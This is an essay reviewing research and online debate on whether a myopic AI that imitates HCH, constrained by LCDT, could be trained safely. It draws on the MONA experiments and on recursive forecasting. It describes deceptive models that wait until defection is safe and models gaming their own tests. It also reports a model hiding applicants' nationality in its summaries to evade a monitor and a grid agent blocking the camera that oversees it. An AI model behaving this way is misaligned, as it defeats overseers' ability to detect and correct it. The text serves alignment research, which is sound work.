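1. A good pivotal act is a non-myopic problem, one that inherently requires doing things over a long time.
2. A myopic solver can't solve a non-myopic problem unless the problem is trivial.

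Hubinger accepted the first and rejected the second. A myopic solver can output whatever HCH would do, and HCH can think about the long term. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that the far-sighted reasoning had moved into HCH, which would now be either dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

The user dxu developed this reply into a dilemma, presenting it as a model of Yudkowsky's view and not necessarily dxu's own. If the agent fully copies a far-sighted process, it also copies any tendency to deceive, so it is no safer than the original. If it copies too roughly to pick up the deception, it probably also misses the planning ability that made the process useful. Good planners discover deception among other strategies, and filtering out harmful plans while keeping useful ones would require knowledge of what humans value. dxu compared Hubinger's proposals to a perpetual motion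 machine with extra gears, which only make the impossible part harder to find.

Hubinger answered that developers should choose a process that isn't deceptive and copy all of it, rather than filter anything out. They need the simulator because processes such as HCH, which might be both safe and competitive, are far too inefficient to run directly. This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it changes what the myopic agent contributes. The agent makes HCH practical to use without adding dangers of its own, and the safety of its answers depends entirely on the second premise, that HCH is safe to copy.

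Edouard Harris, another participant, restated the plan using a trustworthy man called Bob. If developers could run a copy of Bob's mind a million times faster, he would have a million years to think in one year. They can't copy his brain, so they train a model to act as he does and speed that up. Harris guessed that Yudkowsky would ask where to find a trustworthy enough Bob. Yudkowsky instead objected that the copies would be imperfect, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone. He thought that even a perfectly simulated Bob would eventually break if developers did complicated enough things with him, but that schemes based on HCH would fail long before then.

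Hubinger agreed that a model which merely behaves like Bob would be unsafe to amplify. His claim was about a model that tries to match what an amplified Bob would say. He thought most kinds of agent would be dangerous even with that aim, because they would seek resources and other advantages to help them imitate. He believed that some simple kinds of agent would not do this, and offered LCDT as a proof that such agents are possible. The fourth premise addresses whether training can produce one.

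TekhneMakre suspected that such an agent barely makes sense. To imitate a person well, it has to organise its own thinking and reason about distant consequences, which means trying to do things other than imitate. Hubinger conceded that a model with these abilities would by default come to value distant results, but denied that it must. The two therefore disagreed about how unusual the agent would be. Yudkowsky's principle cannot settle that, because it shows that the simulator must contain dangerous abilities but not, as the biographer's example makes clear, that it must use them for an aim of its own. But an agent that knows how to plan far ahead needs only a different aim to become dangerous, so small errors in the aim matter more than in a less capable system.

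Two other comments discussed alternatives to simulating HCH. Wentworth thought an AI that accurately imitates human alignment researchers, and does the same kind of work, has at least as good a chance of solving alignment as they do. He expected HCH to be much worse than ordinary research in both safety and capability. Donald Hobson suggested leaving the long-range planning to human engineers. A computer could search every arrangement of 100 atoms in a box one nanometre wide for the one that best transmits a turning force, or for the smallest working logic gate. People could then assemble the parts into a larger design, perhaps by copying an existing microprocessor. This would respect Yudkowsky's principle because people would do the far-reaching reasoning, but the AI would do much less of the work than a simulator of HCH would.

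### Agents inside the simulation

Collman's strongest objection is that an accurate simulation of agents probably contains agents, and LCDT prevents the simulator from steering them. Suppose the simulator could let its simulated copies of H work for longer, which would raise its chance of matching HCH from 0.6 to 0.9, entirely through what the copies decide. A CDT agent would make the change. An LCDT agent with an even prior expects a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 chance of matching HCH whether or not it makes the change, so it has no reason to make it, just as it has no reason to ask a person to open a door.

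Hubinger first replied that LCDT lets the agent influence things that also depend on other agents, as long as its influence doesn't pass through those agents. The agent can therefore change its own answer to agree with HCH, even though it can't change what HCH says. Collman accepted this for the final answer, but he was concerned about the many adjustments the simulator makes before reaching it. An adjustment might affect the result partly through simulated agents and partly in other ways. The simulator would count only the effects that don't pass through those agents, so it would often be wrong about which adjustments help.

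Hubinger then called this "a real concern". He pointed out that the problem arises only if the simulator runs agents inside itself. An LCDT agent would try to predict HCH by other means, as someone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without playing out the moves. Predicting HCH this way might even be safer. But he admitted it might be impossible to simulate agents efficiently without creating some.

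Collman doubted that the distinction would hold. If a simulation gives the same answer as an agent to every question, it behaves as an agent, whatever happens inside. A modeller could describe either the simulation or a human being as a collection of parts, none of which is an agent, and LCDT would give people no protection if it allowed that description. A test that classifies every human as an agent should therefore also classify a good simulation of HCH as one.

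The labels also have to meet two conflicting requirements. In the second version of Argmax HCH, the LCDT agent refrains from corrupting its model only because the simulated copies of H are labelled as agents. For it to improve the simulation by adjusting those copies, they would have to not be labelled as agents. LCDT doesn't separate helpful adjustments from corrupting ones, because it makes the agent indifferent to both.

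Hubinger thought the agent needed a way to divide its decisions into separate computations and to know which to label as agents. He noted that every theory based on CDT has some version of this problem, and hoped that finite factored sets, a mathematical alternative to causal diagrams, would help. Collman considered a hierarchy in which each LCDT agent could influence other LCDT agents of a higher rank, but expected it not to work. The hierarchy also wouldn't help with agents that the simulator creates by accident, because an agent that is completely indifferent to its influence on other agents can't also take care to avoid creating them.

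Holtman found the combination of LCDT and HCH elegant as a thought experiment, but worried that the simulated humans might realise where they were and want revenge on whoever had put them there. HCH's safety depends on the copies of H wanting to help, and a copy might no longer want to if she learned that she was one of a billion people who would exist for a day.

Another commenter raised the reverse problem, in which a hostile agent simulates 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and rewards each copy for a particular action. If the LCDT agent thought it was equally likely to be any of the copies or the original, it would put the chance of being a copy at 1,000 in 1,001, and might take that action to get the reward. LCDT wouldn't prevent this, because a simple program could check the action and give the reward, and LCDT wouldn't cut the causal arrow to that program. The commenter suggested better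 beliefs or a different decision theory as fixes.

A strict simulator of HCH should be harder to bribe, because its only goal is to match HCH, and a hostile agent can't change what HCH would say. But the simulator learns about H from evidence, and someone who controlled its whole environment could give it false evidence about her.

In the later discussion of Hubinger's plan, Collman still thought LCDT removed the incentives it was meant to remove, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful". Hubinger didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because having to define an agent makes the theory more complicated than he would like. He hoped for a simpler theory of agents that care only about their own output and have a fixed idea of what that output is. Such a theory might avoid Collman's problem, since it wouldn't need to label anything inside the simulation, but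 Hubinger had only sketched it.

### Where the model of HCH comes from

Argmax HCH assumes that the agent already has a good model of HCH. A researcher whom Hubinger was mentoring asked where the agent would get one. If someone supplies the finished model, the LCDT agent only repeats its output, and the safety problem lies in whatever produced the model. If the agent has to build the model, it must improve itself over many steps, and an LCDT agent sees no point in changing its later self.

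Shimi and Hubinger's separation of learning from deciding solves this problem if learning happens automatically, as it does in a young child. But a capable learner also makes choices, such as which book to read or which calculation to try first. If these count as decisions, LCDT makes the agent indifferent between the options whenever the benefit comes through its later self. If they don't count, LCDT doesn't govern a powerful part of the agent.

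Training could build the causal diagram instead, and the agent would only use it. The proof that LCDT agents don't deceive would then not cover the process that built the diagram. The mentored researcher also worried that two errors might cancel. If an agent scores better when it influences people, which LCDT forbids, training could distort the diagram until people no longer appear as agents. The agent would then influence people while still following LCDT perfectly. Developers could reward accurate diagrams as well as good answers, but they would need a way to tell when a diagram was accurate.

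Shimi mentioned another way to give an LCDT agent a reason to improve its model of another agent, which is to have its task measure the model's quality directly instead of through the other agent's actions. This might make Collman's problem less severe. But it would also give the agent a second objective, and the agent could raise its score for model quality by tampering with the measurement unless the developers prevented that too.

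### Stronger targets than HCH

Even if all these problems can be solved, the simulator cannot be more capable than HCH. Hubinger conceded that imitating HCH is probably not powerful enough for a pivotal act such as designing a nanosystem. He still considered HCH a good illustration of myopia, and thought developers could replace it with a stronger objective that was safe as long as the agent pursuing it was myopic.

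His preferred example was imitative generalisation. In this method, the model outputs the hypothesis with the highest value of

HCH's prior × likelihood.

The prior is how plausible HCH considers the hypothesis before seeing the data, and the likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose a river floods more often than it used to. HCH gives the explanation "there is more rain" a prior of 0.6, but the flood records have a likelihood of only 0.001 under it, so the product is 0.0006. "New drains upstream carry water to the river faster" has a prior of only 0.05 but a likelihood of 0.2, so its product is 0.01, about 17 times higher. HCH might never have thought of the drains, but it only has to judge how plausible that explanation is. The model can search through far more hypotheses than any copy of H could invent, which would recover some of the ability that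 Christiano expected imitation to waste.

The same search can find hypotheses that HCH judges wrongly. Suppose a large table of numbers fits the records with a likelihood of 0.9. If HCH sensibly gives an incomprehensible table a prior of one in a billion, the table loses. If a misleading explanation comes with the table and persuades HCH to raise the prior to 0.02, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.018 and the table wins. The model can benefit from HCH's mistake immediately, so myopia doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it. Hubinger nevertheless thought this objective was safe for a myopic optimiser, though not for one that plans for later gains.

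Hubinger's other example was AI safety via market making, which turns a debate into a series of predictions. One model predicts what a human will conclude about a question after hearing all the arguments. Another looks for the argument that will change the prediction most. For example, the first model might predict that an engineer will end up 60% confident that the north bank is a safe site for the barrier. The second model produces a survey that shows soft ground, and the prediction falls to 20%. It then argues that deep foundations would solve the problem, and the prediction rises to 55%. The process ends when no new argument changes the prediction much. Both models can be myopic, because the first model's only objective is to make an accurate prediction and the second's is to change that prediction with its next argument.

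Hubinger suspected that myopic models in these roles wouldn't deceive in his sense but would exploit the human's approval in unsafe ways. An argument can change the engineer's mind because it is true or because it is persuasive, and the second model gets the same credit either way. He thought this was less bad than deception and that extensive testing and retraining might fix it, but he still called it "a pretty serious problem".

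Both objectives gain power by letting a model propose things for HCH or a human to judge. The case for simulating HCH relied on imitation because a model that only copies a judge can't gain by fooling her. A developer who finds HCH too weak and switches to either objective would lose that protection.

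## Whether training could produce such a simulator, and at what cost

Even if a safe simulator of HCH is possible, a developer still has to train one cheaply enough to keep up with rivals. The obvious method is the amplification loop, which Christiano and colleagues tried in 2018 on problems small enough to check. Their trial is evidence about whether the loop can train a model to give good answers, but not about the model's objective.

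### The 2018 trial

In each of the five tasks, the model received a set of facts and answered questions about them. The program that played H saw only small parts of the set.

- Permutations: a rule moves each of 64 items to a new place. Where does a given item end up after k applications?
- Assignments: given a function f and 64 definitions such as "x = f(y, z)", what is the value of a variable?
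- Wildcards: what is the sum of f(x) over all six-digit binary strings x that match a pattern with some digits left open?
- Shortest paths: how far is it from one point in a network to another?
- Separate trees: in a collection of unconnected trees, which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point?

The program split each question by a fixed recipe. The notation σᵏ(x) means the place where item x ends up after k applications of the rule σ. To find σ¹³(x), the program asked the model for σ⁶(x) and got an item y. It then asked for σ⁶(y), got z, and looked up σ(z), because 6 + 6 + 1 = 13. For the simplest questions, such as a single application of σ, it got the correct answer straight from the data.

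Training started with sets of size 8 and moved to larger ones whenever the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. The researchers consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. The finished model answers in one step and may use a quite different method from the recipe. This matters because running the recipes directly would have been inefficient on every task.

The procedure for finding shortest paths is circular, because the program looks for the first step from x towards y by querying the model for that same step. It then gets a second suggestion, either by querying the model again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It checks which suggestions are next to x and, if both are, keeps the one that the model estimates is closer to y. Circular questions can leave HCH with several solutions, most of them useless. The model still learned this task because the random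 neighbours kept supplying new candidates and the program could check part of each answer.

Christiano and colleagues left out most of the difficulties of the real problem. To measure success, they used tasks that a computer can solve, and they started with a mix of questions that already covered every subquestion. In a realistic setting, the developer would have to construct that mix. The researchers also expected to need many more examples of how a real person splits problems, since predicting this might take a high-quality language model. Developers now have such models, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2018.

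### How errors build up

In the permutation task, the trained model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than the model was on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct replies from the model at once. These small losses compound with each level of depth.

If a job has 1,000 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, then the job succeeds with probability

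0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004%. The loop reaches this scale quickly. Suppose that H needs two correct replies from the model for every answer, and that each round of training adds a 1% chance of error. After n rounds, the model is right with probability 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. That is 73% after five rounds and about 0.003% after ten.

Majority votes can repair most of this damage if the copies err independently. The table assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers to a question are the same.

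| Copies answering each step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

Voting also takes fairly little compute in the loop. Asking five copies instead of one makes the model use about five times as much compute in each round, but the increase doesn't multiply from round to round, because the next model learns the voted answer in one step.

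Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the copies share. Suppose that on one step in 1,000, every copy gives the same wrong answer. The chance of finishing a 1,000-step job can't exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, however many copies vote. Shared mistakes are likely in amplification, because the copies are one model with one training history. They also persist, because the next model trains on the majority answer.

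A check that doesn't depend on agreement can catch some of these errors. In the 2018 trial, the program returned a question mark when the model's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, and on shortest paths it could reject a suggested step that led nowhere. This works for answers that are easier to check than to find. For a judgement such as whether a city should build a flood barrier, H may only be able to check the replies against other replies.

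### Imperfect copies of people

Yudkowsky's objection that imitated people are imperfect, and would kill everyone if they did vast amounts of work, involves more than this arithmetic. Edouard Harris tried to restate it in the discussion of Hubinger's 2021 plan. He took the main danger to be the developer's errors in copying the person, even if those errors are random, rather than the person's own untrustworthiness. He argued that a developer who could make copying errors as rare as the person's own lapses would already have built AGI, and that someone else would have built it years earlier by an easier method. Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view.

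The claim about timing seriously challenges the fourth premise, because a safe method can fail simply by arriving too late. The claim about danger needs an extra step. A random error in a permutation gives a wrong number, and most random errors in advice would make it bad advice, not a plan to seize power. Imperfect copies would be lethal only if the errors affected the person's caution or motives, or if something in the system searched for answers that exploit the errors.

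Hubinger expects that kind of error from plain imitation. He thinks a model trained only to act like Bob will probably have some objective of its own that happens to make it behave like Bob, and he doubts that such a model is safe even to train. He proposes aiming instead for a model that tries to match the amplified Bob, but this avoids Yudkowsky's objection only if developers can tell the two kinds of model apart.

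### Same answers, different aims

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 of HCH's answers and it matches every one. At least four kinds of model could do this:

- a myopic simulator, which works out what HCH would say
- a model that has adopted HCH's long-term goals and pursues them itself
- a deceptive model, which gives HCH's answers until it is safe to stop
- a model that predicts what the training records contain, including any mistakes in them

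By Bayes' rule, the evidence changes the odds between two of these models according to

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one ÷ its probability under the other).

All four models would have produced the 10,000 matches with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 and the odds don't change. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them. The models behave differently when they can gain something by departing from HCH's answer, but a developer can't safely give a powerful system a real opportunity to do that.

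LCDT would make training more informative, because an LCDT agent has no reason to save its bad behaviour for later. But this argument assumes that the model follows LCDT, which is what the developer wants to find out.

Ngo thought a system would more naturally learn HCH's goals than the concept of imitating HCH. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong aim, and said that such training was "definitely not the plan". Ngo then asked why myopia would be easier to instil than obedience to humans. Hubinger answered that people already know how to build myopic optimisers if the optimisers don't need to be competitive, but nobody knows how to build an optimiser of any ability level that obeys humans.

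### How complex a myopic simulator would be

If the training answers don't favor one kind of model over another, the outcome depends on which kind training already tends to find. *How complex are myopic imitators?* (2022), written under Hubinger's guidance, addresses this by measuring program length. It treats a trained network as a program and assumes that training picks at random among the programs that fit the data, with each extra bit of length halving a program's chance of being picked. A program 20 bits longer is then about a million times less likely.

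A myopic imitator could be very short. A network trained on a lot of human text presumably contains a routine for predicting what people say, so the imitator only has to call it with the context, a description of the person and the question. In an efficient program, frequently used routines have short names. If a routine accounts for a fraction f of all references in the program, its name takes about −log₂ f bits. That is 10 bits for a routine that accounts for one reference in 1,024, and 11 bits for one in 2,048.

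Under these assumptions, myopic imitators usually beat their deceptive competitors. The two kinds that did best were a straightforward imitator of the human and a predictor of the training set. The first sometimes loses because it can't exploit a certain gap between the training measure and what the developer wants, and the second generalises terribly in some cases.

Errors in the training records could make an honest imitator lose to a deceptive rival. Suppose the imitator's basic program is 10 bits shorter than the rival's. The imitator predicts what H would really say, so it also has to memorise a correction wherever a clerk miscopied her answer. If those corrections take 30 bits and the rival needs no extra bits to predict the clerk's errors, the rival is 20 bits shorter overall. A small number of copying errors would then change the odds from about 1,000 to 1 in the imitator's favour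 to about a million to 1 against it.

Under this analysis, a program made of four parts with 15-bit names is 60 bits long. If many web pages describe it, a network might learn it as a single concept and refer to it in about 40 bits, which is enough to pick out one item in a trillion. Publishing a deceptive algorithm could therefore make it a million times more likely to turn up in a future model, so the author put the detailed comparison in a separate document and scrambled the link.

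The author is quite confident that the assumptions don't fit current deep learning systems, and thinks the method is more valuable than the result. The analysis counters the suspicion that a myopic simulator must be an absurdly complicated thing for training to find, but it gives no reason to expect that ordinary training will find one.

### Looking inside the model

A developer could avoid relying on these odds by examining how the model reasons. The same analysis describes what to look for in a simple case, where a model generates several possible answers and uses internal evaluators to choose among them. The model is myopic if no evaluator whose choice could become the final output takes long-term consequences into account. An evaluator inside the model's simulation of H can be as far-sighted as she is, but the step that selects the final answer must depend only on whether HCH would give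 it. A real network may have no separate evaluators to inspect, or may mix possible answers with other information.

In 2020, Hubinger proposed a version of imitative amplification in which the amplified system, Amp(M), inspects M whenever there is a change in the model M is being trained to match. H and her assistants together should be somewhat more capable than one copy of M, and they can divide the work of inspection among themselves. But the assistants are copies of M, so if M is already deceptive, H is relying on deceptive assistants to help inspect it.

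Hubinger's 2021 plan tries to avoid this circularity by starting early. Developers would first devise a test for myopia and apply it while the model is still too weak to deceive anyone. They would also need a training procedure that always keeps a myopic model myopic. The plan then works like a proof by induction, with the early test as the base case and the training procedure as the step from each model to the next. Finally, developers would search for bad behaviour and train it away, which is safe if the model isn't hiding anything.

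The test should be easier to build than a lie detector, because it only has to work on models that aren't deceptive and is allowed to miss some myopic ones. Hubinger still guessed that it would be the hardest part of the plan. A commenter found a gap in the induction. Under the plan, the model itself carries out later training with the tools developed for the test, and by then its successor may be capable of deception. Those tools aren't guaranteed to work on deceptive models, so developers would first need another way to show that the successor is honest. If they had one, they might not need to check for myopia at all.

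### Asking a language model to predict HCH

A language model has already learned to continue documents, so a developer might skip the loop and prompt one to predict HCH. She could type a question, add a heading such as "HCH's answer", and read the text the model generates.

The model would have to infer what sort of document it was continuing. Nobody has recorded an answer from a full HCH tree, so a page presented as one is much more likely to come from a story, another AI system or a researcher's guess about HCH. A perfect predictor of documents would give the answer that such a source would write, which might be very different from HCH's. It is safer to ask the model to predict one person at a time, as in HCHᴾ, which a developer can check.

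Predictions can also change what they predict. In HCHᴾ, H reads the model's earlier predictions before she answers, so a model could use them to steer her toward answers that are easier to predict. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting* (2026), a proposal published by Redwood Research, mentions two remedies for this kind of problem from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). One is to ask what would happen in an imagined world without the forecaster, and the other is to use a model that ignores the direct influence of its predictions on other agents, as an LCDT agent does. Arun notes that both remedies have their own problems.

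For HCHᴾ, having the model predict as if it were absent would defeat the purpose, because H would lose its help. LCDT fits better, since H keeps that help and the model loses its incentive to steer her. But a developer would still have to train a language model to follow LCDT, because learning to predict text well doesn't teach it to do so.

### MONA and the value of an overseer's foresight

Developers can also train a model with short-sighted rewards and see whether it stays useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this with approval instead of imitation. In MONA, the agent chooses action a in situation s to maximise only

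rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can carry out long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved high score through two or more steps that would not be enough separately.

In the first environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. If every triangle in the tests has two equal sides, a program that always answers "true" passes them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write such easy tests, so it scored well on its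 own tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the thorough set.

The second environment used loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the penalty soon stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 under both training methods. But the model trained the ordinary way reached a score that should have been impossible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, a Welsh teacher it should accept and an English teacher it should reject had identical finances. It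 described the Welsh teacher's debts as very low relative to her income, and stressed how little money the English teacher had left to spend. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

In the third environment, an agent on a grid gets 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the run after one box goes in. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.9. If it blocks the camera with a box and then pushes in both boxes, taking 30 steps in total, it earns 1.7. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

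Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized. This is good evidence that short-sighted training can remove an incentive to cheat that the overseers don't know how to detect. The experiments were small, though. Each language-model task had only two steps, and for the programming task the researchers first told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve. In an auction environment that they left out of the main results, ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

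The method has two weaknesses that matter for simulating HCH. It can't stop cheating within one step, such as writing code that recognises the ten tests and returns the expected outputs. It also requires that approval not depend on what actually happens, because judging a plan by its results brings back the incentive to manipulate whatever produces them. In one experiment, approval of a loan summary depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from it, and the trained model learned to pass nationality on to the frozen copy.

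### What short-sighted training gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent would do as well as an agent trained to maximise total reward if the overseer had perfect foresight. Their more realistic result assumes an overseer who estimates how well things would go if an expert took over after the agent's next action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate does at least as well as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator would only equal her. MONA is therefore one step better than imitation, but it relies on an overseer whom the agent can try to fool.

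Neither method would be likely to find an excellent strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. In the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because nobody would have approved of it, and a simulator of HCH would find it only if HCH did.

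As a compromise, a developer can let the agent look a few steps ahead and rely on approval beyond that. On the grid, when the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, and a longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera. The better the overseer's foresight, the less danger a developer has to accept for a given level of ability, which is a reason to want an overseer as capable as HCH.

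Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can usually notice and correct cheating. They want it ready for systems whose strategies people can't follow. A company that adopts it now accepts its drawbacks before getting most of the benefit.

### A three-month forecast in monthly steps

Forecasting shows how a developer might get far-sighted work from a model that optimizes only for near-term reward. Arun imagines a model called Requiem, whose one-month forecasts are excellent. In August someone asks it about an election in November and gets a polished but unreliable answer. Training could only reward Requiem soon after it answered, so it learned to forecast the next month accurately but only to sound impressive about anything later.

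Recursive forecasting breaks the question into steps of one month. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say in September about its own October forecast. On 7 September, it predicts the October forecast. On 7 October, it predicts the result. Each forecast earns a reward a month later, based on how close it came. Suppose the question is how likely a candidate is to win:

| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | What it turns out to be | Squared error |
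|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 50% | 60% | 0.01 |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 60% | 80% | 0.04 |
| 7 October | The result | 80% | A win, or 100% | 0.04 |

The October model does best by reporting its actual probability that the candidate will win. The September model does best by giving the October forecast it expects on average. If it assigns equal probability to October forecasts of 80% and 40%, it should forecast 60%, which is also its own probability that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August. Each model predicts only one month ahead, but together their forecasts connect the August answer to the November result.

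This connection depends on the last step, when the real result arrives. Without that result, the model could give any forecasts that agreed with one another. HCH has the same problem when a question leads back to itself, and most questions put to HCH never get a real result the way an election forecast does.

A shared bias can also build up along the chain. If the model adds 5 points of optimism to every forecast and expects its later selves to do the same, the October forecast is 5 points too high, the September one 10 and the August one 15. Training on the errors should reduce this bias, because each added 5 points counts as an error. By contrast, a lack of knowledge about elections affects the answer only once.

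Arun describes several situations in which the method fails:

- The developers lose control of the rewards. Asked whether AI systems will take over, the model may give whatever answer it expects those systems to reward.
- The final measurement is poor. Asked which technique for auditing AI systems will work best, the model may name the one that will do best on the developers' test cases and fail on real ones.
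- The forecast changes the outcome. If AI companies hear that their rivals will speed up, they may speed up too, and the forecast comes true because they heard it.
- Developers train another system to get good forecasts. That system then has a reason to tamper with the final measurement.
- The model doesn't believe the promised rewards will come, and goes back to writing impressive answers.

The method also assumes that the model optimizes for reward, so it wouldn't help with a myopic model that optimized for something else, such as pleasing the person asking.

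One reader asked whether it is good to be able to build a far-sighted system from a short-sighted one, since people value myopia for preventing long-range planning. The same question applies to simulating HCH, and the answer depends on what the long-range process optimizes for. Another reader suggested the less demanding method of training the model to forecast events that happened between the end of its training text and the present. Because developers already know the outcomes, they could immediately reward forecasts over months or years, but only over periods no longer than that gap.

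### What a competitor has to match

Hubinger's plan requires the leading AI company to adopt his training method. He expects other companies to then copy it, as they copied the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A commenter replied that companies copied language-model training because it gave the best results, and would not follow a leader that used something worse. Hubinger thought that several other designs might have worked as well as the transformer if anyone had bothered to improve them. He added that for a practical product, "best results" includes doing what the customer wants. The commenter still thought voluntary adoption would be implausible if the method made models more than slightly less capable.

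An HCH simulator would now have to compete with agents that developers train with reinforcement learning over many steps. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. These horizons have grown rapidly, so a simulator that took longer to train than a rival's agent would face more capable competitors by the time it was ready.

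An agent can learn such work from its results, by trying many approaches and keeping those that pass. A simulator of HCH would have to learn it from what H and her assistants would have done, so someone would have to produce or predict their answers for every kind of step. The simulator would also miss any method that no overseer would have thought of. This may be a bigger drawback than the extra computation, which only doubled the amount needed per question in 2018.

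How much a rival gains from those methods depends on how well it can measure success. In the programming experiment, ordinary training did better on the score that the developer could see but worse on the thorough tests. When an agent can cheat the only available measure, part of the rival's lead is illusory, though its customers may take a long time to find out. The lead is real in a domain like Go, where the rules provide a reliable measure of success.
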